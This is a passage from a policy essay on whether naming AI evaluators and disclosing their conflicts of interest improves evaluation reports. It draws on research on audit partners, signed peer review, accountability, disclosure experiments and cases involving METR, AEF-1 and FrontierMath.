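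Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of a bad one. Profit figures always include estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. Researchers predict how large these estimates should be for a given kind of company. If the actual figures differ greatly from the prediction, they treat the difference as a sign that managers may have manipulated the profit and the auditor let it pass.

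In Britain, engagement partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending from April 2009 onward. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British companies before and after the change, and with similar companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe. Audit quality generally improved in Britain, and fees rose. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017) found that the number of financial analysts following British companies also rose, relative to companies in three countries that already required signatures.

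The Netherlands also began requiring individual audit partners to sign their reports. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch audits after the requirement took effect with earlier ones and with British ones, but detected no substantial change in quality.

American regulators debated for six years whether audit partners should sign reports in their own names. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, suggested it in 2009. Accounting firms replied that partners already guarded their reputations, that signing would expose them to lawsuits, and that readers would mistake a team's work for one person's. As a compromise, the board has required firms since 31 January 2017 to name the partner on a separate document, Form AP, which appears on its website up to 35 days after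 the company files the audit report. The partner still signs the report with only the firm's name. Steven Harris, a board member, supported the compromise but thought a personal signature on the report would have made partners feel more responsible.

*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) compared audits in the rule's first year with audits from the year before, and found that audit quality and fees rose and auditors finished sooner. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) began with the same kind of comparison and also found improvements on some measures, but adding control groups removed most of the apparent effect.

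If researchers only compare companies before and after the rule, they can't separate its effect from that of other changes that year, such as the state of the economy. Suppose suspicious adjustments fell by 5% at companies whose audit partner the public could identify for the first time. If they also fell by 5% at companies that had already been naming their partner, the rule can hardly be the reason. Researchers subtract the change in this second group, the control group, from the change in the group that the rule affected, a method called *difference-in-differences*. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the rule took effect.

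Cunningham and colleagues used two main control groups. For the first, they searched the websites of 1,500 large American companies and found 167 that had already identified the partner in published material from their annual meetings. The second was companies whose auditors had signed the audit report in the seven months before the rule took effect.

| Measure | First year against the year before | Against companies that had already named the partner | Against companies with slightly earlier audits |
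|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained accounting adjustments | Fell | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Estimated likelihood of misstated accounts | Fell | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Probable errors in auditors' opinions on internal controls | Rose | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Audit fees | Rose | Rose about 4% | No clear effect |

They used nine measures of quality, and eight showed no clear effect of the rule. On the ninth, companies became quicker to report bad news in their earnings. With nine measures, one positive result could be luck, though this one appeared in comparisons with both control groups.

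A study can also fail to find a clear effect because it was too small. Here, in the comparison with companies that had already named their partner, the 95% confidence interval for unexplained adjustments ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Carcello and Li estimated a fall of 0.041 in Britain on a similar measure, so an American improvement even half as large is unlikely. Chan Li worked on both studies, so the difference in results is not simply a disagreement between rival groups of researchers.

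One plausible explanation is that a name on a separate form has less effect than a signature on the report. Another is that American auditors had little room to improve, because they already faced inspections, penalties and private lawsuits. AI evaluators face much less of this, so naming them might change their behaviour more. That is only an inference, and the Dutch result suggests that a signature on the report may not be enough.

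Names may become more useful as readers learn more about the people named. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), by Daniel Aobdia, Vincent Castellani and Paul Richardson, examines cases in which a company had to correct accounts that an audit partner had approved. Shares in the same partner's other clients returned 0.86 percentage points less around the announcement than shares in other affected companies, and the gap was larger when the error was more severe. Investors apparently looked up the partner's other clients. An earlier study had found no significant market reaction to the forms naming audit partners, which makes sense because investors learn little from an unfamiliar name until a problem emerges with that partner's work. The post discloses that Aobdia advises the board that wrote the naming rule.

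METR's readers could use names in the same way. But financial accounts have an official process for correcting errors, and investors can see every correction. AI evaluators have few agreed ways of establishing that a past conclusion was wrong, so a named person's track record would build up slowly.

Naming can also change how an employer uses its staff. In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye model mathematically how disclosure shows rival employers who the best partners are. To keep those partners, an audit firm may give them clients that suit them less well and do less for their careers, which can lower audit quality. The result is theoretical, but AI companies can pay far more than nonprofits like METR, so an evaluation organisation might have a similar reason to keep its best people off the byline.

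### Signed reviews of scientific papers

Studies of auditors depend on the rules governments introduce. Journal editors can run a stronger test because they can choose at random which reviewers to name. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) describes such a trial at the BMJ. Editors chose two reviewers for each of 125 papers, and the journal asked one of them, picked at random by a computer, for permission to reveal their name to the paper's authors. Two editors who did not know who had agreed to be named then scored each review from 1 to 5.

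Reviews by named reviewers averaged 3.09 for quality, and those by anonymous reviewers averaged 3.06. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor, and the confidence interval excluded anything that large. Authors whose papers were reviewed also scored the reviews, giving named reviewers 2.99 and anonymous ones 2.83, a gap too small to be confident about. Naming reviewers had its clearest effect on recruitment. In the group that would be named, 35% of the reviewers the journal first approached declined, compared with 23% in the anonymous group. Nine of the 44 who declined to review under their own names gave opposition to open review as their main reason.

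The scores covered things like whether a reviewer discussed the methods and supported criticisms with evidence, but not whether the criticisms were right. An earlier trial came closer to measuring that by sending all its reviewers the same paper with errors planted in it. Of the 221 who commented, those the journal had assigned to be named were no better at finding the errors than the others. This may be the most relevant result in the literature for AI evaluation, since readers of a risk assessment mainly want to know whether the evaluators missed something.

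By the time of the BMJ's next trial, its reviewers routinely signed their reports to authors. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) tested the effect of also warning reviewers that the journal might post their signed reports on its website. Across 471 papers, the average quality of the reports differed by 0.04 points between the two groups, too little to matter. Warned reviewers spent 182 minutes on a report, 25 minutes longer than the others.

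In that trial, 55% of the reviewers the BMJ approached declined to take part. They declined before learning which group they would be in, and the researchers had no figure for ordinary refusals over the same period, so it is unclear how many were put off by the prospect of signing in public. The refusals still limit the main result, because only people willing to have their signed reviews made public took part. They may already have been careful, and the warning might have changed the others' behaviour more. The journal also invited reviewers and authors to report in confidence any harm from open reviewing, and received one report in nearly five years. But general medicine, unlike AI evaluation, is a large field where reviewers and authors seldom know each other.

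Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined trials at several medical journals and found that naming reviewers improved their reports by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect equal to roughly a tenth of a point on the BMJ's scale. *The academic impact of Open Science* similarly concludes that the effects on quality range from neutral to positive. It includes a trial at a psychiatry journal in which signed reviews scored significantly higher than anonymous ones, averaging 3.35 against 3.14. The signed reviews were also slightly more courteous, although most of the anonymous reviewers were polite too. Reviewers who had refused to take part in that trial wrote worse reviews than either group, so losing them might not lower the quality of a journal's reviews much.

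Named reviewers were also less likely to recommend rejection. Bruce and colleagues found that their odds of doing so were 0.56 times those of anonymous reviewers. If half of anonymous reviewers would recommend rejecting a paper, this implies that about 36% of named ones would. The size of the effect varied considerably between trials, and nobody knows whether the additional papers spared rejection were good enough to publish. But the result is worrying for AI evaluation, where the equivalent of the paper's author is a large company that may one day offer the evaluator a job. A named evaluator might write a more careful report but hesitate to call the model dangerous.

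Bruce and colleagues also examined two trials in which adding a statistician to a paper's reviewers improved the quality of the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations. The comparison with naming is loose, because the researchers measured the quality of the paper rather than the review, and both trials came from one Spanish journal. Even so, an AI evaluator with a little money to spend on accuracy would probably do better to hire another expert to check the work than to add names to the report.

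AI researchers have taken part in one trial of naming. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) studied the reviewers of a 2022 conference on uncertainty in AI. The organisers randomly chose whether a paper's reviewers could see one another's names while they discussed it online, with 289 reviewers in each group. Authors never learned who the reviewers were.

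When reviewers could see one another's names, the final decisions were closer to the scores that senior reviewers had given. Reviewers were no more polite than when they were anonymous. Junior reviewers posted about equally often in both groups, but their opinions seem to have counted for less when names were visible. About 7% of survey respondents said they had experienced dishonest behaviour, at this conference or elsewhere, because reviewers' names were visible to one another. Respondents slightly preferred anonymity, and said that feeling safe to express an opinion mattered most to them.

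An evaluation team could learn from this and still name everyone in its published report. METR's staff, for example, disagreed about how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. If they had first written down their estimates anonymously, a junior member who knew the data well would have had a better chance of changing the others' minds.

### When being accountable improves judgement

For decades, psychologists have studied how accountability affects people's decisions, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify their decisions to someone. Aleksovska et al. (2019) counted 266 such experiments in 211 studies.

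Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the evidence on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or makes bias worse. They concluded that people think more open-mindedly and self-critically if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, wants to hear how people reached their judgement, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

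When people know what their audience wants to hear, the easiest course is to say it. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's earlier work, traces this to his assumption that people generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to. People who learn only after making a decision that they will have to justify it tend to look for arguments that they were right. Accountability also can't supply missing knowledge, so someone who doesn't understand a statistical problem won't solve it by worrying about it more.

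Most of these experiments took place in laboratories. One exception, *Do the Right Thing*, studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

The effect of naming an AI evaluator depends heavily on whom they expect to please. An Anthropic employee who signed a system card would answer to the public in principle, but Anthropic decides on promotions, and the employee knows when the company hopes to release the model. METR's staff face readers who want a warning and companies that would prefer reassurance. Because these audiences want different conclusions, a named METR evaluator may have a stronger reason to think the question through, unless one audience has much more power over their career.

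The same idea may explain why named reviewers become gentler while named auditors do more checking. A reviewer mainly worries about offending an author who may later judge the reviewer's own work. An auditor also has to worry about angering investors and regulators if the accounts turn out to be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which auditors under greater pressure made more cautious judgements and ran more checks, which raised costs without necessarily making the audit more effective. Naming an AI evaluator could have either effect, depending on whether the developer or the public has more power to punish the evaluator for a mistake.

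Naming people can influence how they work only if they know beforehand that they will be named. A toxicologist who directs a study, for example, knows from the start that she will answer for it. If an AI company adds names only after a report is finished, it is too late to influence how people did the work, and the company may have given them a reason to defend it.

Organisations can also choose whether to hold people accountable for their decision process or for the outcome. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of accountability for process, and discusses blind spots in that research. Accountability for process suits AI evaluation because the outcome may take years to appear, or never appear. If a developer releases a model and no catastrophe follows, the evaluators who called the risk low may have been right or lucky, but other researchers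 can judge their reasoning without waiting to find out. However, people may follow a poor procedure perfectly, as some toxicologists did when they kept excellent records of experiments on rats that were insensitive to the chemical being tested.

### The signature study that nobody could repeat

The American audit regulator also argued for signatures in 2009 on the grounds that "the act of signing itself" changes how people behave. In 2012, three studies by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman in *PNAS* seemed to show that people were more honest if they signed a promise of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Several government agencies adopted the practice of signing first.

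In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) ran five related experiments with 4,559 participants and found no effect. All five of the original authors joined them in publishing the result. In Scientific American's *When We’re Wrong, It’s Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So*, members of the group write that they also repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 20 times as many people in each condition, and it failed to replicate.

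In 2021, Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, published evidence of fabricated data in the 2012 paper's field study of car insurance customers. *PNAS* retracted the paper on 13 September that year, according to a note by Mazar on Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*, a page where the authors account for their joint work.

These experiments remove a popular reason for expecting a signature line to make people honest. They do not show that signing is useless, because they all compared signing in one place with signing in another. A sign-off for AI evaluations should rely on what the signer must check and what happens if the statement is false.

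Five scientists put their names on the paper, but it still contained invented data. Having named authors did help later, because there were identifiable people to repeat the experiments and admit the failure. But outsiders exposed the fabrication by examining the data, which the authors had posted with their 2020 paper. Most of the evidence came from researchers who chose to remain anonymous. Readers did not need to know who these researchers were, because anyone could check the data themselves.

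### Do names make the public trust a report more?

Surveys suggest that people like openness in research. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in 2019, 57% said they would trust scientific findings more if the researchers made their data public, 34% said it would make no difference, and 8% said they would trust them less. The question was about data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of naming authors. Respondents were also predicting their own reactions, and few members of the public will ever look at raw data.

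In Germany in 2022, Rosman and colleagues surveyed 504 people and ran an experiment with 588 to test whether openness changes how people react to a study they are shown. They found some evidence that people trust research more if the scientists share their materials, data and code, but the results were less consistent in the experiment than in the survey. This pattern is common because people reading about a study may not notice its transparency unless they are asked about it directly.

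Publishing more information doesn't always increase trust. Nonprofit Quarterly describes research on American public institutions that had adopted tougher accountability measures, such as publishing school results. Many people remained disappointed in the institutions, doubted that the figures were accurate or important, and suspected that officials could manipulate them. An AI company that published a long list of evaluators might face the same suspicion, since it had chosen and paid them.

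People seem to care what kind of organisation tests AI systems. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 who should test them for safety, independent experts were a more popular choice than either the government or the companies. That supports outside evaluation, but it doesn't show that people want to know the experts' names. Most would not recognise any of the names on a METR report. The readers who would are journalists, officials and other researchers, and what they say about a report may shape the public's view of it.

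More trust is not always better, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She distinguished trust, which other people give, from trustworthiness, which a person or institution must have. In her view, people should aim to trust those who are competent, honest and reliable, and to distrust those who are not. A publisher who persuades everyone to trust a careless report has made matters worse. O'Neill thought deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and she doubted that transparency reliably helps, because people who know that everything they write will become public may censor themselves or shade the truth.

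By O'Neill's standard, the names on the glyphosate review that Monsanto's staff helped to write did harm, because they led people to trust it more than it deserved. The study of audit partners offers a better model, because investors responded as O'Neill would want. They trusted an audit less if its named partner had previously approved accounts that proved wrong, rather than simply trusting it more because they could see a name.

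A poll showing rising confidence in AI evaluation reports would be poor evidence that naming evaluators had worked, because it wouldn't show whether readers could tell good reports from bad ones. A researcher could test this by giving people pairs of reports, one of which contains a serious error, and varying whether they see the evaluators' names and past work. If people accepted the flawed report because a famous scientist had signed it, naming would have increased trust in a report that didn't deserve it.

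### How someone could test naming on AI evaluators

The BMJ's trials would be difficult to repeat with whole AI evaluation reports. Its researchers calculated that they needed 95 papers, each with one named and one anonymous reviewer, to detect a difference an editor would care about. METR published only a handful of reports on new models in 2026, each on a different model under different conditions. A before-and-after comparison would be no better, because evaluators' methods and access change from month to month, and those changes could explain any improvement after METR began naming its staff.

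Researchers could collect far more data by studying individual grading decisions instead of whole reports. For one report, an evaluator may have to decide hundreds of times whether a model solved a task as intended or exploited a bug. An organisation could include some attempts for which it already knew the right answer, randomly choose which decisions to publish with the grader's name, and tell the graders which ones before they began. The results would show whether named graders made fewer mistakes, took longer, or decided unclear cases in the model's favour more often. The organisation should also record who refuses to take part, because the BMJ found its clearest effect in refusals, and people may refuse because they fear what follows publication.

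Such a trial would cost little and could settle whether naming people makes them count more carefully. It would be much less informative about the final judgement of risk, which a few senior people make once per report while a company waits for the answer.

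## What should evaluators disclose about their interests, and does disclosure help?

The people who make the final judgement of risk may have reasons to prefer one answer, and readers can rarely learn those reasons from names alone. An evaluator may want a job at the company under test, own shares in it or need its permission to test the next model. Evaluators have begun to publish rules about such ties, and a critic has recently shown that those rules leave out a lot. Researchers, mostly in medicine and psychology, have also studied whether declaring an interest helps.

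### Who pays, and in what form

METR is funded by donations and says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. But it does use "significant free tokens" from them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that cut off METR's tokens would damage more than one project. Readers could judge this dependence better if METR published the value of the tokens each year.

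Some evaluators think the companies they evaluate should pay them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges clients a fair market rate because it wants evaluation to become a normal industry in which people earn a living. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on the result, or grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Fees are easy to declare, but a firm that relies on them needs the next contract, which gives it a reason to please the client even when no single payment depends on a finding.

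The largest arrangement so far is between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic listed financial independence as something an evaluator needs. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so the firm would easily survive losing Anthropic's money. Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the work, may depend on it much more.

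Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe would be awkward for a firm selling it to clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators, published the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, says that such evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture seems not to meet.

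Donors can have interests too. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, and METR acknowledges recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the rule on its website does not mention investors. An investment in an AI company does not mean that a donor wants reassuring reports. Tallinn, for example, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, despite his investment in Anthropic. Readers still need to know about both his investment and his opinions.

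Personal ties are harder to see from outside. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which people may keep when they leave, so a former employee can profit from a company's success for years. An evaluator's husband may work at the company being evaluated. Even an evaluator with no such ties may worry about being invited back. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote in their October review that they expected future engagements with Anthropic to be on different terms, so they were assessing a company they expected to work with again.

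### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to declare

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's attempt to set minimum terms. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and has a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with a report. The forum says METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were among the first to use it.

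Section 2.2 of the standard requires that the company whose system is being tested have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. If OpenAI owned an evaluator, that evaluator could not meet the standard when assessing OpenAI, even if it disclosed the ownership.

Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose clearly any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation, and follows this with specific questions. Evaluators must say if a competitor of the company under test owns part of their organisation, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for that company or a direct competitor. AEF-1 also covers shares that a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant holds directly. An evaluator with one of these ties can still comply if it declares the tie.

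The forum's letter of September 2026 is stricter than AEF-1 on some points. It would rule out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, and it doesn't limit this to the company under test. It would also rule out any reward that depends on the findings, and it says evaluators should have funding they can count on even if they embarrass the company. But evaluators fill in AEF-1, whereas the letter is a list of demands.

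### Bak-Coleman's criticism

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, began with the forum's members, arguing that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluation organisations, and that staff move freely among all three. He asked how people would react if oil companies, a charity with oil money and an environmental evaluator were connected in the same way. His standard was METR's own conflict policy, under which staff are to write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them.

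That question is worth asking, but METR's staff are badly placed to answer it about themselves. Someone who knows a colleague is honest will struggle to imagine how that colleague's job offer looks to a stranger, so METR could ask an outsider to apply the test.

After the first post, people involved in the forum contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed him to AEF-1. He replied in December, in the second post, that AEF-1 made matters look better than they were. He described a hypothetical evaluator whose sister holds shares in the company being tested, whose father invested in the company and funds the evaluator through a charity, and who receives a generous job offer from the company during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

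He also gave four real cases:

- **Job talks.** One of the METR evaluators who assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".
- **Past consulting.** Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.
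- **A recent job.** Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credited him in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*. OpenAI was among the companies the report covered, but its AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job.
- **A competitor's investment.** OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025.

In the first case METR's "No" was accurate, because someone discussing a job does not yet have it. METR also disclosed the talks in the same report, and Bak-Coleman's evidence is a link to that disclosure. A list of the team's names would not have revealed a private conversation with a recruiter. The case reflects a weakness in the checklist more than a lack of candour from METR. But disclosing the talks doesn't settle whether the person should have stayed on the team, which was small enough that one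 person could have had a large influence on the assessment.

Hewitt's and Cunningham's cases are different because their names were public, which let Bak-Coleman trace both ties. Anyone who saw Hewitt's name on the Transluce report could also find it on OpenAI's system card, and Cunningham had written about his move on his own website. If both reports had named only an organisation, outsiders would have had little chance of finding either tie.

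Readers who know about a tie still can't tell which way it might bias someone. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after warning colleagues of a growing tension between rigorous research and advocacy for the company. He might be harder on OpenAI than a stranger would be, or he might still own its shares. The report could have disclosed when he left and whether he still had a financial interest in the company.

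Anthropic's investment in Goodfire became public through company announcements. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control. A small shareholding probably gives Anthropic little say over what Goodfire reports. Still, a critical report on OpenAI could benefit one of Goodfire's investors, and OpenAI's customers should be able to learn that from the report itself.

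Bak-Coleman somewhat overstates the gap. Section 2.4's general instruction covers any relevant conflict, including a pending job offer or a sister's shares, and METR evidently disclosed the job talks although the employment question did not require it. His point about the missing questions is still strong. People filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and a reader who sees a column of reassuring answers may not look for an exception elsewhere in a long report.

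### How recent is recent?

Journals routinely require disclosure of past interests. The ICMJE disclosure form covers relationships from the previous 36 months, and support for the study itself with no time limit. JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, also covers three years, and PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, covers the 48 months before submission. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* about eight months after Cunningham left OpenAI, so any of these rules would have covered his former job.

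Whether the disclosure period is three years or four matters less than having one. Any cut-off is arbitrary, and evaluators may still hold shares they acquired before it. A sensible form for AI evaluators would cover employment and consulting in the past three years, and shares and options regardless of when they were acquired.

Evaluators should be asked separately about future jobs. The Nature group of journals asks authors to declare anticipated employment with any organisation that could gain or lose from the paper. Other professions require more than disclosure. Under the American accountants' code of conduct, a member of an audit team who is discussing a job with the client must tell the firm and stop work on the audit at once. US federal law bars officials from taking part in matters that affect the finances of an organisation where they are negotiating a job. Under either rule, METR's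 evaluator would have had to leave the team when the talks began.

Small fields can compromise when a strict rule would exclude too many experts. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. Bak-Coleman notes that an expert with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Evaluators could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI trains its models but leave the conclusion about risk to colleagues.

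### FrontierMath: a disclosure that came too late

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Specialists wrote the problems and kept them secret so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

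OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Several of the mathematicians had not known this. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six significant contributors did not know about OpenAI's special access, and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

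OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no good evidence that it broke the agreement. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than in OpenAI's December test. The difference doesn't show cheating either, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power, the released model was not the one it had tested in December, and Epoch's set of problems had changed. But people who had just learned about the funding had good reason to wonder whether the first score was fair, and Epoch could not prove to them that it was. If the score was fair, the secrecy may have hurt OpenAI too.

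Epoch's paper had a long list of named authors from the start, but readers still could not tell who had paid for the work. Contributors could not make an informed choice about taking part, and a note added afterwards came too late to change that. The remedy is simple in principle: evaluators should refuse any contract that forbids them to name their funder, and should tell contributors about the funding before they begin.

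### Does money change the findings?

Medical researchers have much better evidence than AI researchers on how funding relates to a study's conclusions. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical research, Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies had favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the company-funded ones would.

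On most of the usual checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, the company-funded studies were about as good as the rest, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who had received which treatment. The reviewers therefore could not explain the bias by carelessness. It may come from choices that those checks do not cover, such as testing a new drug against a weak dose of an old one. It also came from interpretation, because the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

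Companies may also fund trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work. That would produce some favourable results without any bias, so the 1.27 may not be due to funding alone.

AI evaluators have a great deal of freedom in how they test a model and how they interpret its score. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that honest methods can allow a very wide range of answers, so a funder who wants a favorable result doesn't need to ask for a false number.

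Avoiding company money doesn't remove the problem if the researchers have ties of their own. Ahn and colleagues (2017) checked 195 drug trials for ties between the lead investigators and the manufacturers, such as consulting fees and shares. At least one lead investigator had such a tie in 76% of the trials with positive results, compared with 49% of the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for who had funded the trial. This doesn't prove that the ties caused the results, because companies may hire investigators who already get positive ones. The study applies more directly to METR than the Cochrane review does, because METR takes no company money but employs people with past jobs and friends in the industry.

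### What happens when people declare an interest

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked one group of students, the estimators, to guess the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, sent the estimators suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimator guessed high, and the estimator learned of the conflict in only half of those cases.

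Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 when the conflict was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough. Disclosure therefore benefited the advisers and left the estimators, whom it was meant to protect, with higher guesses and larger errors than when the conflict was hidden.

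Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted. They may also have felt that giving fair warning entitled them to push harder. An AI evaluator could react in either way, but the experiment was unusually favourable to exaggeration. The advisers were anonymous students in a one-off game, and nobody could check their reasoning or hold a bad suggestion against them later. A METR evaluator who slanted a result would have to justify the method to specialists and might work in the same field for another twenty years.

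Disclosure worked better when people could choose whether to have the conflict. In experiments by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down so that they had nothing to declare. This suggests that a disclosure rule helps most before the report is written. An evaluator who expects to publish the value of her shares may sell them, and an organisation that must list its funders may refuse a gift. The rule can do little to remove ties that people can't give up, such as a past job.

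John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) tested whether experts use disclosures by randomly assigning 838 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* either to see the conflicts of interest that authors had declared or not to see them. Across 1,480 papers, reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. The confidence interval for the difference ran from -0.05 to 0.14, so an important effect is unlikely. Most of the reviewers surveyed thought conflicts of interest mattered and believed they could correct for them.

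Perhaps the reviewers were right to judge each paper on its merits, since a conflict of interest doesn't make a paper bad. But a declaration gave them no way to work out how much a consulting fee might have altered the analysis, and readers of an AI report have the same difficulty. If METR reported that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, readers might not know whether to lower their estimate of Anthropic's progress, raise it, or leave it alone.

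Disclosure can also make people too suspicious of good research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying how rigorous each trial was and who had paid for it. Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when they read that a company had funded its trial, and they marked down rigorous trials as much as weak ones.

These results do not justify secrecy, because they concern how individual readers use a single declaration. Journalists, rival researchers and regulators can learn more from many declarations. The Cochrane reviewers, for example, could compare company-funded studies with others only because publications recorded who had paid. Nobody can yet make this comparison for AI evaluations because, as Staufer and colleagues found, few reports explain how the publisher chose and paid its evaluators.

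### When to disclose, step aside or change the funding

A declaration is enough when the tie is weak or old and readers can check the work. If a former OpenAI consultant counts the steps a model completed and the logs are public, others can recount them, and the declaration gives them a reason to consider doing so. The declaration should state who has the tie, what it is worth, when it ended and which part of the report that person worked on. If METR had a good reason to withhold the name, it could still give the other details, for example by saying that the evaluator who was discussing a job had analysed benchmark scores but had no part in the central estimate.

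Recusal is better than disclosure when one analyst has a current interest in the company, such as job talks or unsold shares, and the work involves judgement that readers cannot check. Apollo already recuses staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation, while METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose those that remain. The argument for recusal was especially strong in METR's assessment of Anthropic, because the redactions left readers little to check. An evaluator could lose a good analyst at a bad moment, but job talks can usually wait a few weeks, and a company that seriously wants independent evaluation could agree not to recruit from the team until the report is out.

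A rule against hiring anyone who has worked at an AI company would do more harm than good. Former employees know which results a company might leave out, and few other people have trained a frontier model. Selling their shares and waiting before assessing their former employer would deal with the more serious conflicts.

Neither remedy helps when the whole organisation has the conflict. If Faculty depends on Anthropic's money, all its staff have an interest in keeping the client, and Accenture can't recuse all of them. Payment then has to come through someone other than the company under test. For this reason, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a new body to fund and accredit evaluators, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, from Tech Policy Press, suggests a common fund that AI companies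 would pay into. Even with different funding, the company could still choose its evaluators and drop one whose last report it disliked, as companies can already do with METR, which works unpaid.

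## How much of the method must be published for others to check a result?

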